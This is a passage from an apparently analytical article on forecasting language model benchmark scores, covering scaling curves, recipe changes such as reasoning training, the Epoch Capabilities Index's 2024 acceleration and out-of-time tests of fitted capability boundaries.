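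Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same task data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models improved far more than newer ones, whose advantage fell to half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. The improvement since November 2023 in the best score at each level of compute shrank to about a sixth of its former size.

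The researchers could also reproduce the gap between newer and older models. Fine-tuning only some of the older models gave those models an advantage of 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, and further tuning of all the models removed it. The gap also depended on the question format. MMLU usually has a model pick one of four options. When the researchers instead compared the probability the model assigned to each answer as a continuation of the question, newer models had no significant advantage. On two other benchmarks that normally use this second format, switching to multiple choice created a gap of 11 to 12 points.

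The break in the MMLU curve was real, because a curve that fit the older models well would still have underestimated the newer ones. But the newer models had apparently become better at answering multiple-choice questions, so the same knowledge produced a higher score, without learning much more per FLOP about the subjects in the test. A forecaster who treated the 7 points as a general compute multiplier and applied it to a test in another format would overestimate the newer models.

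The mathematics result is harder to interpret because practice on 600,000 problems teaches both mathematics and the test format. If newer models had learned more mathematics in pretraining, giving all models the same extensive practice could erase that advantage. The equal scores show that older models could acquire the skill with little extra compute, but they don't show that newer models lacked it before the practice.

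Equal tuning also made scores easier to predict from small models. Fine-tuning older models on 64,000 multiple-choice questions lowered the training compute at which they began to beat guessing on MMLU from about 1.3 × 10^22 to 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP. A linear fit to the logarithm of compute then explained 95% of the variation in their scores, up from 63%. A lack of training on the multiple-choice format therefore partly explained why ability had seemed to jump at a certain scale.

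### Adding the recipe to the prediction

*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) used differences between open models to predict their scores. It covered 92 base models with 11 million to 110 billion parameters, released between 2019 and 2024. The recorded features included the type of normalization, the positional encoding, and the shares of web text, code, books and academic writing in the training data.

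Where developers hadn't disclosed the training data, the researchers estimated its makeup from text the models generated. They prompted each model with only a start-of-text marker, collected 5,000 to 10,000 passages and had another language model classify them. For models with documented data, the share of web-like passages had a correlation of 0.92 with the actual share of web text. Outsiders can use this method to learn something about an undisclosed recipe, although post-training would probably change what a model writes.

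They then trained decision-tree models to predict scores on 12 benchmarks, with and without the recipe features. Adding these features reduced the average error on every benchmark, by 3% to 28%. On GSM8K, the error fell from 6.0 to 5.1 percentage points, and on HumanEval from 8.1 to 6.9. Most of the influential features concerned data or model size. Architectural details that don't affect size had only minor effects, which agrees with the small gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured for most changes to the transformer.

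The share of code in the training data mattered especially. Models trained on more code did better at programming but worse at several language tasks, and 15% to 25% code seemed a good compromise. The original comparison couldn't show cause and effect, but when Liu and colleagues trained 460-million-parameter models on different mixtures, the results largely agreed with it.

More surprisingly, switching from a simple log-linear formula to decision trees cut the average error on GSM8K from 11.0 points to 6.0, even though both used only parameter and training token counts. This improvement is much larger than the one from adding the recipe. The trees can fit more complicated curves, but token counts may also indicate a model's age. Developers have tended to train newer models on more text, so a high token count partly reflects a newer recipe.

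Including recipe features in the fit would help with models from the same period but not with a new recipe. Liu and colleagues tested their predictions on held-out models from the same collection, not on later releases, and their decision trees can't extrapolate beyond the range of the data they were fitted to. The collection also excluded mixture-of-experts models and all post-training. A recipe feature is useful only if some earlier models had it, so the base models in the collection couldn't show what reinforcement learning for reasoning adds.

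### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI's 2025 models show how far a forecast based only on pretraining compute can go wrong. GPT-4.5, released in February, was a very large pretrained model without reasoning training. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes OpenAI's chief system architect saying that the company was aiming for another tenfold increase in scale and had to spread training across several clusters. OpenAI charged 10 to 15 times as much per token for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o.

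In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow fitted a curve to eight Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and used it to estimate how much GPT-4.5 should gain from ten times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as estimated, so its pretraining wasn't a failure.

The capability scale of Ho and colleagues gives a similar result. With their average slope, ten times the compute adds 0.39 units, and GPT-4.5 scored 0.49 above GPT-4. The remaining 0.10 implies a recipe about 1.8 times as efficient as GPT-4's. If recipes became 6 times as efficient each year, the gain over the 23 months between the two releases should have been about 30-fold. Even with the slope most favourable to GPT-4.5, its recipe was only about 6 times as efficient as GPT-4's. GPT-4.5 therefore gained about as much as expected from its extra compute, but its recipe improved far less than the estimated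 trend. GPT-4 may have been unusually efficient for its time, and much of the progress after it came from reasoning training, which GPT-4.5 didn't have.

Smaller models with better training were already competitive. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who believes that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and would have seen this as a disaster.

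GPT-5 followed in August. Continuing the growth of earlier GPT generations would have required about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining, according to Transformer, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. At its high reasoning setting, GPT-5 was still 0.56 units more capable, so a curve that predicts capability from pretraining compute alone would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 above it. With the average slope, GPT-4.5's recipe would have needed 28 times as much compute to match GPT-5, and the slopes of the individual Llama families give 16 to 106 times. Some of that difference comes from longer answers rather than better training.

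Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes the drop in training compute to OpenAI's decision to scale up post-training on a smaller model. The comparison covers only the final training runs. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, once the company had worked out how to keep scaling post-training productively.

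## Changes in the pace of capability over time

Release dates are public, unlike training compute, so researchers can also plot capability against time and look for a change in the trend. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising faster in 2024, around the time developers began to release reasoning models. The acceleration is probably real, and a change of recipe is the best explanation for most of it. It is less clear how wrong a forecast based on the older trend would have been, because that trend is fitted to so few models.

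### One scale for many benchmarks

A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because most saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) builds on the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, S = σ(a·(Q − D)), where S is a model's score, Q is its capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the steepness of the benchmark's sigmoid. Models tested on more than one benchmark make it possible to put the benchmarks on a common scale. If several models score about 90% on one test and 10% on another, the fit gives the second test a higher difficulty. A new model tested only on hard benchmarks can then be compared with an old one tested only on easy ones. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark scores per model and sets the units by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150.

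On this scale, a steady gain in points per year adds a steady amount to the logit of every benchmark score, but not to the score itself. On a benchmark with a steepness of 0.15 per point, a gain of 8 points raises a score from 50% to 77%, and the next 8 points raise it only to 92%. Epoch AI says that the slope means nothing in absolute terms and that only a change in slope shows faster or slower progress. The index also doesn't measure usefulness directly. In November 2026, its top two models both fell short of the standard expected of an employee on real work tasks, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

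Capability can also follow a straight line over time while recipes improve. In Ho and colleagues' formula, Q = k·ln C + b, this happens if compute grows by the same factor every year and b, the recipe term, rises steadily. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart on their scale and about 24 points apart on the index. At that ratio, and with their average k, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 9 points to the index, and their estimate of recipe progress adds about 7 points a year. If compute also grew fourfold a year, the index would rise by about 12 points a year, with more than half of the rise coming from better recipes. A forecaster who extends a straight line through time is therefore assuming that recipes will keep improving, and the line should bend only if the growth rate of compute or the rate of recipe progress changes.

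### The bend of April 2024

Epoch AI looked for such a change in 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. The analysis used only the models that set a new record, of which there were 17, and fitted two straight segments that meet at a breakpoint, t₀:

Q(t) = v + b₁·min(0, t − t₀) + b₂·max(0, t − t₀)

Here v is the value at the breakpoint, and b₁ and b₂ are the slopes before and after it. The researchers tried 5,000 dates for t₀, fitted the other constants by least squares each time and kept the date with the smallest squared error, 8 April 2024. The slope rose from 8.3 points per year before that date to 15.5 after it, an increase of 85%. Growth in METR's measure of how long a task AI models can complete also sped up, by 40% in October 2024.

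These estimates are quite uncertain. When Epoch AI resampled the models and repeated the fit, the 90% intervals were 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the increase and March 2023 to August 2024 for the breakpoint. The evidence favours two segments over one by 13.5 to 1 on AIC, a measure that rewards a close fit and penalises extra constants. With only 17 points, the usual small-sample correction reduces this to between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, depending on whether the noise level counts as a constant.

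Only six of the 17 records came before the breakpoint, and three of those date from December 2021 and January 2022. GPT-4 was the only new record between March 2022 and February 2024. The early values are also very rough. The interval for DeepMind's Gopher, the oldest model in the series, is about 82 to 110, and Epoch AI advises caution with all values from before 2023.

The breakpoint is five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, and even the late end of the interval is before that date. Reasoning training could still be the cause, because the fit requires the two segments to meet and so can't represent a sudden jump. If capability jumped in September and then rose faster, the fitted line would have to bend earlier to reach the new level in time.

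### Reasoning models and the rest

In a later analysis, Epoch AI fitted two separate lines that didn't have to meet. The scores of record-setting non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, while those of record-setting reasoning models rose by 14 points a year from September 2024 to June 2026. When the first reasoning models came out, their line was already 4.7 points above the other. Extended backwards, the lines cross in early February 2024, so a jump in September is compatible with the earlier breakpoint.

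The published 90% interval for the non-reasoning line can also be used to test for a regime change. If reasoning models followed the same line, about one in ten would fall outside the interval. Of the seven released by the end of February 2025, three (o1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) scored above it and none scored below it. However, Epoch AI fitted the line to data from the whole period, so nobody could have used this interval in advance.

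The categories are crude. Apart from those seven, every model up to GPT-4.5 counts as non-reasoning and every later model counts as reasoning, so after February 2025 the label depends only on release date. Pairs of related models give better evidence about the recipe. DeepSeek-V3 has 133.1 points, and R1, which DeepSeek built from V3's base model, has 139.7. Epoch AI estimates that R1's total training compute was only 18% higher than V3's, which would be worth less than one point. Two July 2025 versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, one that reasons at length and one that doesn't, are 5.7 points apart. Part of each gap comes from inference compute.

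Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared the two-line description with seven alternatives, including a single straight line, a line with a breakpoint chosen automatically, and quadratic, exponential and hyperbolic curves. The researchers judged each curve by its predictions:

1. They fitted it to the models released before a cut-off date.
2. They measured its error on models released in the following six months.
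3. They moved the cut-off forward by one observation and repeated the test.

They did this for the index, METR's series, a combined index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, in which models write code for small machine-learning tasks. The first three showed strong evidence of acceleration, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best across them. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the researchers could not determine a precise growth rate.

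Agreement among three of the four measures is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the general index and the mathematics index share benchmarks, and all three cover many of the same models. The two-line description also has an unfair advantage in this test, because it uses each new model's type as well as its date. Its second line can't be fitted until some reasoning models exist. The comparison therefore shows that the two lines describe the change well once it has begun, but not that anyone could have predicted it.

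WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. Epoch AI suggests this could be because models get only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed an acceleration.

### Other explanations for the bend

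A search over 5,000 dates will find some bend even in a straight trend with random noise. But later models did not fall back toward the old line, as they should have if the 2024 bend were only noise. The published slopes and records imply a value of 129.4 at the breakpoint. Extended to 9 June 2026, six months beyond the data, the steeper segment gives 162.9 and the older one 147.5. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came out that day and scored 162.5. These values come from different editions of the index, but revisions to the leading models' scores are far too small to explain the 15-point difference between its score and the older line.

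Faster growth in training compute could also bend the line without any change of recipe. If so, the bend should disappear when capability is plotted against compute. At 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, going from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year would require the yearly growth factor for compute to rise about sixfold, for example from 4 to 25. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and that GPT-5, 29 months later, used 6.6 × 10^25, only three times as much. That increase accounts for about 4 of the 24 points between them. Even the top of the estimated range for GPT-5, 2 × 10^26 FLOP, would account for only about 9.

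Total spending on compute has grown much faster than that, by a factor of 4 a year at Anthropic and 3 at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI. But growth at a steady rate would produce a straight line. Spending could explain the bend only if its growth sped up or if developers began to get more from each experiment. In the second case, spending would have caused the bend by improving the recipe, so spending and recipe changes aren't entirely separate explanations.

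Benchmark choice is harder to rule out as an explanation for the faster pace. If developers mainly improved models at the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, progress should speed up only on measures of those tasks. WeirdML V2 weakly fits this prediction. Epoch AI notes that the three measures that sped up concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. If this explanation is right, the recipe would still have changed, but the faster pace would apply to a narrower range of abilities than the name of the index suggests.

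A dispute about a possible second bend shows how much these choices matter. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and published its findings in November 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's own version of the index. On the original index, every record from mid-November 2025 to June 2026 was within 2 points of a single straight line.

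The two indexes cover different models and tasks. Anthropic's results include unreleased models, which raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that Anthropic's index also contains more programming and multi-step tasks, while mathematics has more influence at the top of the original. METR ruled out faster growth of training compute as the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But METR also cautioned, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. A slow period before a breakpoint makes the later speed-up look larger. This could also apply to the 2024 bend, since the record rose by less than one point in the year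 after GPT-4.

The statistical method could also affect the bend. On 4 November 2026, Epoch AI announced a switch to a Bayesian model, meant to give better-justified uncertainty estimates and allow direct comparisons between models. All the index values and slopes here come from the earlier method. If the bend reflects a real change in the models, it should still appear under the new method, although its date and size may shift. If it depends on how the old method linked easy and hard benchmarks, it should shrink.

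A single scale may also be too simple. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* rebuilds the Bayesian version with multiple dimensions and finds four, covering fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. If these improve at different rates, a change in the mixture of benchmarks could bend the combined index even while each ability follows a straight line. Refitting the trend with a fixed mixture would test this.

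Other explanations accept the change of recipe but disagree about how long its effects will last. If the gain were a one-off, the index would have jumped and then returned to its old slope, which hasn't happened. Popst, commenting on the Alignment Forum, notes that the bend came at least 18 months before AI coding tools could have sped up research much, and suggests that developers are scaling up expensive new methods from a very low starting point, so the faster pace may be temporary. On this view, the slope should fall once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the training budget and can no longer grow tenfold cheaply. By June 2026 the index had risen steadily for 21 months, and no such slowdown had appeared.

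### A forecast from early 2024

A forecaster at the start of March 2024 could have tried to extend the older trend. The index didn't exist yet, so this exercise uses values estimated later. Six models had set records by then: Gopher, GLaM, Megatron-Turing NLG, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which had been released the day before. The forecast depends on how the forecaster uses these records. The table compares the forecasts from three methods with the actual records, which were 154.0 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025 and 162.5 for Claude Fable 5, still the highest value when Epoch AI downloaded the data on 1 September 2026.

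| Method | Forecast for 18 November 2025 | Miss | Forecast for 1 September 2026 | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line through all six records | 145.4 | 8.6 | 152.5 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus plus 8.3 points a year | 140.9 | 13.1 | 147.5 | 15.0 |
| Line through GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus only | 127.9 | 26.0 | 128.6 | 33.9 |

All three forecasts are too low. The middle one uses the slope fitted to later data, which a forecaster in 2024 could not have known exactly. At 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, the middle forecast's shortfall for November 2025 is equivalent to about 29 times as much compute, and the six-record line's shortfall to about 9 times as much. These factors are in addition to the compute growth and recipe progress already included in the old trend.

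Changes between editions make a smaller difference. The forecasts and the 2025 result use values published after December 2025, while the 2026 result comes from the September 2026 edition. That edition lowers Gemini 3 Pro to 153.1, which would reduce the first set of misses by about 0.9 points, and adds GPT-5.2 Pro, which reached 155.1 in December 2025. Claude 3 Opus's score changed by less than 0.1 points, but some weaker models' scores changed by more than 4. The new edition also splits the Gemini 1.5 Pro entry (May 2024, 132.3 points) into a May version at 127.2 and a September version at 132.7. It leaves out models from before 2023, so the six-record line can't be recalculated from it.

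The six records also scatter widely around their line. An ordinary 90% prediction interval would have run from about 124 to 167 for November 2025 and from 127 to 178 for September 2026, and both results fall well inside. Reasoning models did not break this curve under the definition of a regime change used here, because the interval would have covered almost any plausible result. A forecast that gave only the central line would have been wrong by about 9 points, but the interval would have been too wide to be of much use to readers.

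## Tests that fit older models and predict newer ones

The forecast of the capability index from early 2024 was based on only six models. There are thousands of open models, whose parameters anyone can download, and their benchmark scores allow stricter tests. In an *out-of-time test*, researchers fit a curve to models released before a certain date and check its predictions against models released later. Curves fitted to open models have predicted later scores well on several multiple-choice benchmarks but badly in mathematics. The good results are weaker evidence than they seem because many of the later models were fine-tuned from the same base models as the earlier ones.

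### Prediction under a nearly fixed recipe

To judge a bad prediction for newer models, it helps to know how large the errors are when the recipe stays the same. In their tests on Pythia, Schaeffer and colleagues used 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a set of competition problems, with many attempts at each. They fitted

−ln P = E₀ + C₀·C^(−α)

P is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over the problems. With one attempt per GSM8K problem, the error in forecasting −ln P for the run that used the most compute levelled off at about 10%. If the true success rate is 5%, this error gives a forecast of 3.7% or 6.7%. With 10,000 attempts per problem, the fit needed models within a factor of about 30 of that run's compute, while a factor of 100 was enough for single attempts.

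The fitted ceilings were much less reliable. For single attempts on GSM8K, E₀ was about 2, so no amount of compute would raise the success rate above e^(−2), or 14%. A second formula, with separate terms for parameters and training tokens, fit the data better and put the ceiling at 2%. But the largest Delphi model, trained with about five times the compute of the largest Pythia run, scored 25.9%. The two projects may have prompted their models differently, so the comparison is rough, but neither ceiling would have been much use for forecasting a newer recipe.

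Schaeffer and colleagues also tried replacing compute with the probability that a model assigns to a correct worked solution. The constants in the resulting formula barely changed even when the fit used only models trained with up to 100,000 times less compute than the target, though its forecasts were no more accurate overall. A forecaster can't measure this probability before the model exists, and predicting it from compute would again require assuming a fixed recipe.

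Many benchmarks don't follow a smooth curve. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had predicted a model's error rate from its loss. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of the tasks (39%). On each of the other 28, scores either fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or showed no trend.

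The 39% figure depends partly on counting sudden jumps as failures, although a sigmoid can fit a jump once some models are past it. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that none of the 46 tasks required the model to write its own answer, so the figure doesn't apply directly to open-ended mathematics or programming.

Small changes in set-up could reverse a trend. The earlier study had trained models on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on held-out text from C4, the RedPajama models scored higher on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, than C4 models with the same loss. When they measured loss on computer code instead, the C4 models scored higher at the same loss. The order reversed because changing the held-out text changed the models' losses but not their CoQA scores.

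Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks that appeared in two studies and found that three showed different trends in each. On CommonsenseQA, scores followed a clean curve in one study but rose and fell in the other, which had given models fewer answers to choose from. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the trend disappeared in one study because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues say better methods may eventually make such curves more reliable. Until then, a bad prediction for a newer model isn't enough to show that a new recipe broke the curve, especially if researchers tested the old and new models in different ways.

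### A few capabilities behind many benchmarks

If one recipe turns compute into capability more efficiently than another, a forecaster can leave compute out and predict a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, developed this method as follows:

1. They collected the scores of 77 base models, from 21 families, on eight common benchmarks.
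2. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. One combination accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and three for about 97%.
3. They treated these three combinations as measures of underlying capabilities and fitted a sigmoid from them to the score on a new task.

In formulas, for a model m from family f,

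S_m = θ_f·log C_m + ν_f

score = σ(β·S_m + α)

S_m is the list of the model's three capabilities and C_m is its training compute. The constants θ_f and ν_f are specific to the family and describe how efficiently its recipe turns compute into capability, while β and α are the same for every family. A better recipe therefore changes only the first formula, and a forecaster who knows a model's capabilities can use the second without knowing its compute.

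Microsoft's Phi-2 shows why a single measure of efficiency isn't enough. It took 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP to train and scored 49% on HumanEval, a coding test, while Llama 2 70B took 37 times as much compute and scored 30%. But on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Phi-2 scored 75%, slightly below even the smallest Llama 2 model. Its FLOP count also understates the compute it required, because it omits the compute used to generate its synthetic training text.

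Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, then predicted the performance of the 30 trained with more. On tasks such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, where ability had seemed to appear suddenly at a certain scale, predictions from capabilities were much more accurate than predictions from compute. They also used weaker models' results to predict GPT-4's scores on two tests of AI agents, which have to take many actions in a row.

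They published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models. These included Llama 3.1 405B, which used 45 times the compute of Llama 2 70B by the 6ND estimate, assuming it was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The forecasts were accurate for the abilities that appear suddenly. The forecasts for GSM8K without written reasoning were somewhat off, but still better than those based on compute. The newer models came from eight families with different data and architectures, so the method worked despite at least moderate changes in training recipe.

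The method could not have predicted those models before their developers trained them, because it needs a model's scores on the common benchmarks. Forecasting an untrained model would require θ_f and ν_f for a recipe that nobody has used yet. The method is more useful for estimating how an existing model would do on a test that is expensive to run.

Ruan and colleagues' test also ended eleven days before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and they say they did not study intensive use of inference compute. Reasoning training could break the second formula because it improves some abilities far more than others. Suppose a mathematics score equals σ(S) among older models, where S is a capability estimated from other benchmarks. If reasoning training raises S by 0.3 but the logit of the mathematics score by 2, a model that scored 50% before will score 88%, while the formula predicts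 57%. Some of the eight benchmarks, including HellaSwag, also saturate quickly, so they can't separate the strongest models.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used a related method in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, at the start of the reasoning era. They compared six forecasting methods on 38 older models, then used release dates to predict a model's Elo rating (a score based on people's choices between pairs of answers) and the rating to predict its performance as an agent. They forecast that at the start of 2026, agents with little special preparation would score 54% on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and the best agents would score 87%. Because the method starts from release dates, it assumes that compute and recipes together keep improving at the old pace. They warn that the forecasts might be too low because they leave out recent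 growth in inference compute.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at the University of Oxford, Kearns (2026) argues that the main principal component is largely a proxy for model size, and that it also fits noise in the benchmarks, which makes it less useful for predicting scores on new ones. Kearns proposes a statistical model that allows for measurement error, in which size influences capabilities and capabilities influence scores, and reports more accurate predictions on benchmarks left out of the fit. If Kearns is right, the main component could miss an improvement that doesn't depend on size, although the thesis tested new benchmarks rather than a new generation of models.

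### Boundaries fitted to thousands of models

Zhang and colleagues went back to pretraining compute as the predictor and ran the largest out-of-time test so far described here. They used scores from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models on six benchmarks. To estimate the 98% capability boundary, they fitted a sigmoid by minimising a loss that treats misses above and below it differently:

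loss = 0.98·(y − q) if y is above q, and 0.02·(q − y) if it is below

Here y is a model's score and q is the boundary at that model's compute. Suppose 100 models have the same compute and two of them are above the boundary. For each unit the boundary rises by a small amount, the loss from those two models falls by 2 × 0.98 and the loss from the other 98 grows by 98 × 0.02. Both amounts are 1.96, so the boundary stays where it is.

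A curve through the best score at each level of compute would be easier to explain but much less stable. One fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B scored 83% on BBH, while the next-best version of the same base model scored 36%. Leaked test questions may explain such an outlier, but Zhang and colleagues did not investigate its cause. The best score also tends to rise simply because people submit more models.

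They divided the models into four periods, one up to June 2024 and one for each of the next three quarters, then fitted a boundary to each period and tested it on the next. They measured *coverage error*, the share of new models on or below the boundary minus the intended 98%. The error stayed within 2 percentage points on BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and MuSR (a test of multi-step reasoning). In the earliest test, too many new models exceeded the boundary on MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in MATH, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions.

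| Benchmark | Boundary at 10^24 FLOP | Gain from post-training | Boundary over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 70% | Small | Stable |
| GPQA | 42% | Small | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | 56% | Small | Stable |
| MuSR | 54% | Small | Stable |
| IFEval | 83% | Large | Rose at first |
| MATH Level 5 | 54% | Large | Kept rising |

Zhang and colleagues then tested more than 2,000 other open models, released between April 2024 and March 2026, that were not on the leaderboard. The old boundaries still lay above nearly all the best scores, except in mathematics, where the boundary rose mainly for models with a lot of compute. That pattern could still come from a constant compute multiplier, which adds very few points where scores are close to zero.

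To follow the change over a longer time, they fitted a separate boundary to model size and release date:

logit(q) = α + β·x + φ(t) + δ·g(t) + θ·x·g(t)

Here x is the logarithm of the number of parameters, φ(t) is a smooth trend over time, and g(t) is 0 for early models and 1 for late ones. The last term allows the effect of size to change over time. Between the earliest and latest dates in the data, the estimated boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro.

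These figures compare models of the same size but not the same training compute, because developers have trained newer models of a given size on more text. They therefore don't measure efficiency gains. The mathematics result is still hard to reconcile with the boundary in the table. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on about 13 trillion tokens uses 10^24 FLOP, for which the compute boundary gives 54%. If the 94% estimate is even roughly right, a developer who took 54% as the best realistic score would have greatly underestimated late models.

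A boundary can also seem stable from one quarter to the next and still move a long way, as the MMLU-Pro figures show. Going from 15% to 52% adds 1.8 to the logit. Spread evenly over the 15 quarters from mid-2022 to March 2026, that is 0.12 a quarter, enough to raise a score of 50% to only 53%. This drift would hardly be noticeable in a forecast one quarter ahead, but it would make a three-year forecast badly wrong.

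### How demanding the tests were

A coverage error within 2 points allows a lot of change. Coverage can't exceed 100%, so the error can't exceed +2 points. An error of −2 points means that 4% of new models exceeded the boundary, twice the intended share. Suppose that 2% of the old models scored above 55% and 4% scored above 50%. If every new model then scored 5 points higher, 4% would score above 55%, and the coverage error would still be within 2 points.

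Averaged over all six benchmarks and three tests, the sigmoid's calibration error (the absolute value of the coverage error) was 2.2%. A boundary that ignored compute and gave every model the same limit had an error of 3.6%, so including compute helped. A boundary set at a score of 100% would be useless for forecasting, but its error would have been only 2.0%, lower than the sigmoid's, because no model could exceed it.

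The asymmetric loss used for fitting is a better test because it also penalises a boundary that is needlessly high. On the next period's models, the loss was 0.0049 for the sigmoid, 21% lower than the 0.0062 for the constant limit. If scores averaged 40%, a boundary at 100% would have a loss of 0.012. The sigmoid is therefore informative, and its calibration error was 1.8% on the models used to fit it and only slightly higher on new ones. But much of the difference between models at the top is still unrelated to pretraining compute.

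Many of the new models also came from older base models. In the third quarter of 2024, 357 models came from base models that had at least ten fine-tuned versions in that period. Of these, 202 used a base model that had already been common in the previous period, such as Llama 3 8B or Mistral 7B. For those 202, pretraining was unchanged, so the test could detect only changes in post-training. Because Zhang and colleagues scored new models only where the two compute ranges overlap, the test also doesn't apply to the larger models that forecasters usually care about.

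The later collection has the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues list the base models for 1,346 of the newly tested models, and at least 1,051 of these (78%) came from base models released in 2024 or earlier. Only 171 clearly came from the newer Qwen3, Gemma 3 and SmolLM3 families.

The horizontal axis shows only the base model's pretraining compute, so distillation and reinforcement learning can raise a model's score without moving it along that axis. The boundary can still hold on benchmarks where these methods have little effect. In the table, the boundary was stable on exactly the four benchmarks where post-training made little difference.

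Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing knowledge, which depends on scale, from reasoning, which post-training can improve. But BBH and MuSR test reasoning, and their boundaries hardly moved. The answer format is at least as good an explanation. The leaderboard scores the four stable benchmarks as multiple-choice tests, comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the listed answers, so the model can't work through the problem first. On MATH Level 5 and IFEval, the model writes its own answer. The stable boundaries may therefore show that reasoning training doesn't help much when a model can't reason before answering.

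Better preparation for the tests could also have moved the mathematics boundary. It accounted for much of the apparent progress in earlier comparisons of released models. Leaked questions could have contributed too. Zhang and colleagues checked whether models released after the 2025 AIME did better on it than their scores on another mathematics test would predict. Among 90 models, they found a small advantage that could easily have been chance (p = 0.15). This doesn't rule out leaks on MATH Level 5, whose problems were public before any of these models came out.

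Results from other collections suggest that the stability is less general. On the first version of the leaderboard, the boundaries for GSM8K and for TruthfulQA, a test of avoiding common misconceptions, rose sharply between the first two periods. By the third period, more compute brought little or no improvement on any benchmark except MMLU. Among leading commercial models with known compute, GPQA scores rose with pretraining compute, but scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock version of the AIME did not, so a curve based on pretraining compute would have been of little use for forecasting those two.

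## Forecasting methods that allow for a change of recipe

Forecasters have at least seven ways to allow for a change of recipe. Six need evidence from the new recipe, such as small trial runs, early scores or finished models, so they help only once that recipe exists. The seventh assigns a probability to changes that haven't happened yet, and its numbers are the hardest to justify. The worked examples below use the same sigmoid as before, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds 1.5 to the logit of the score.

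### Refitting on small runs

A developer who changes the recipe can train a new series of small models and fit a new curve to them. The new curve captures any change in the compute multiplier or loss floor and, if the small runs span several compute budgets, in the exponent. The developer still has to assume that the large run will follow the same curve as the small ones, but not that recipes stay the same over time.

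*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* predicts the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion, using small runs that took about 1% of the target compute. The method therefore takes little enough compute to repeat when the recipe changes. Its tests stop well short of 70 billion parameters, and accuracy on questions in multiple-choice format was harder to extrapolate. Outsiders mostly can't use the method, because they rarely know the recipe and because 1% of a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is still more than ten times the compute of that 13-billion-parameter model.

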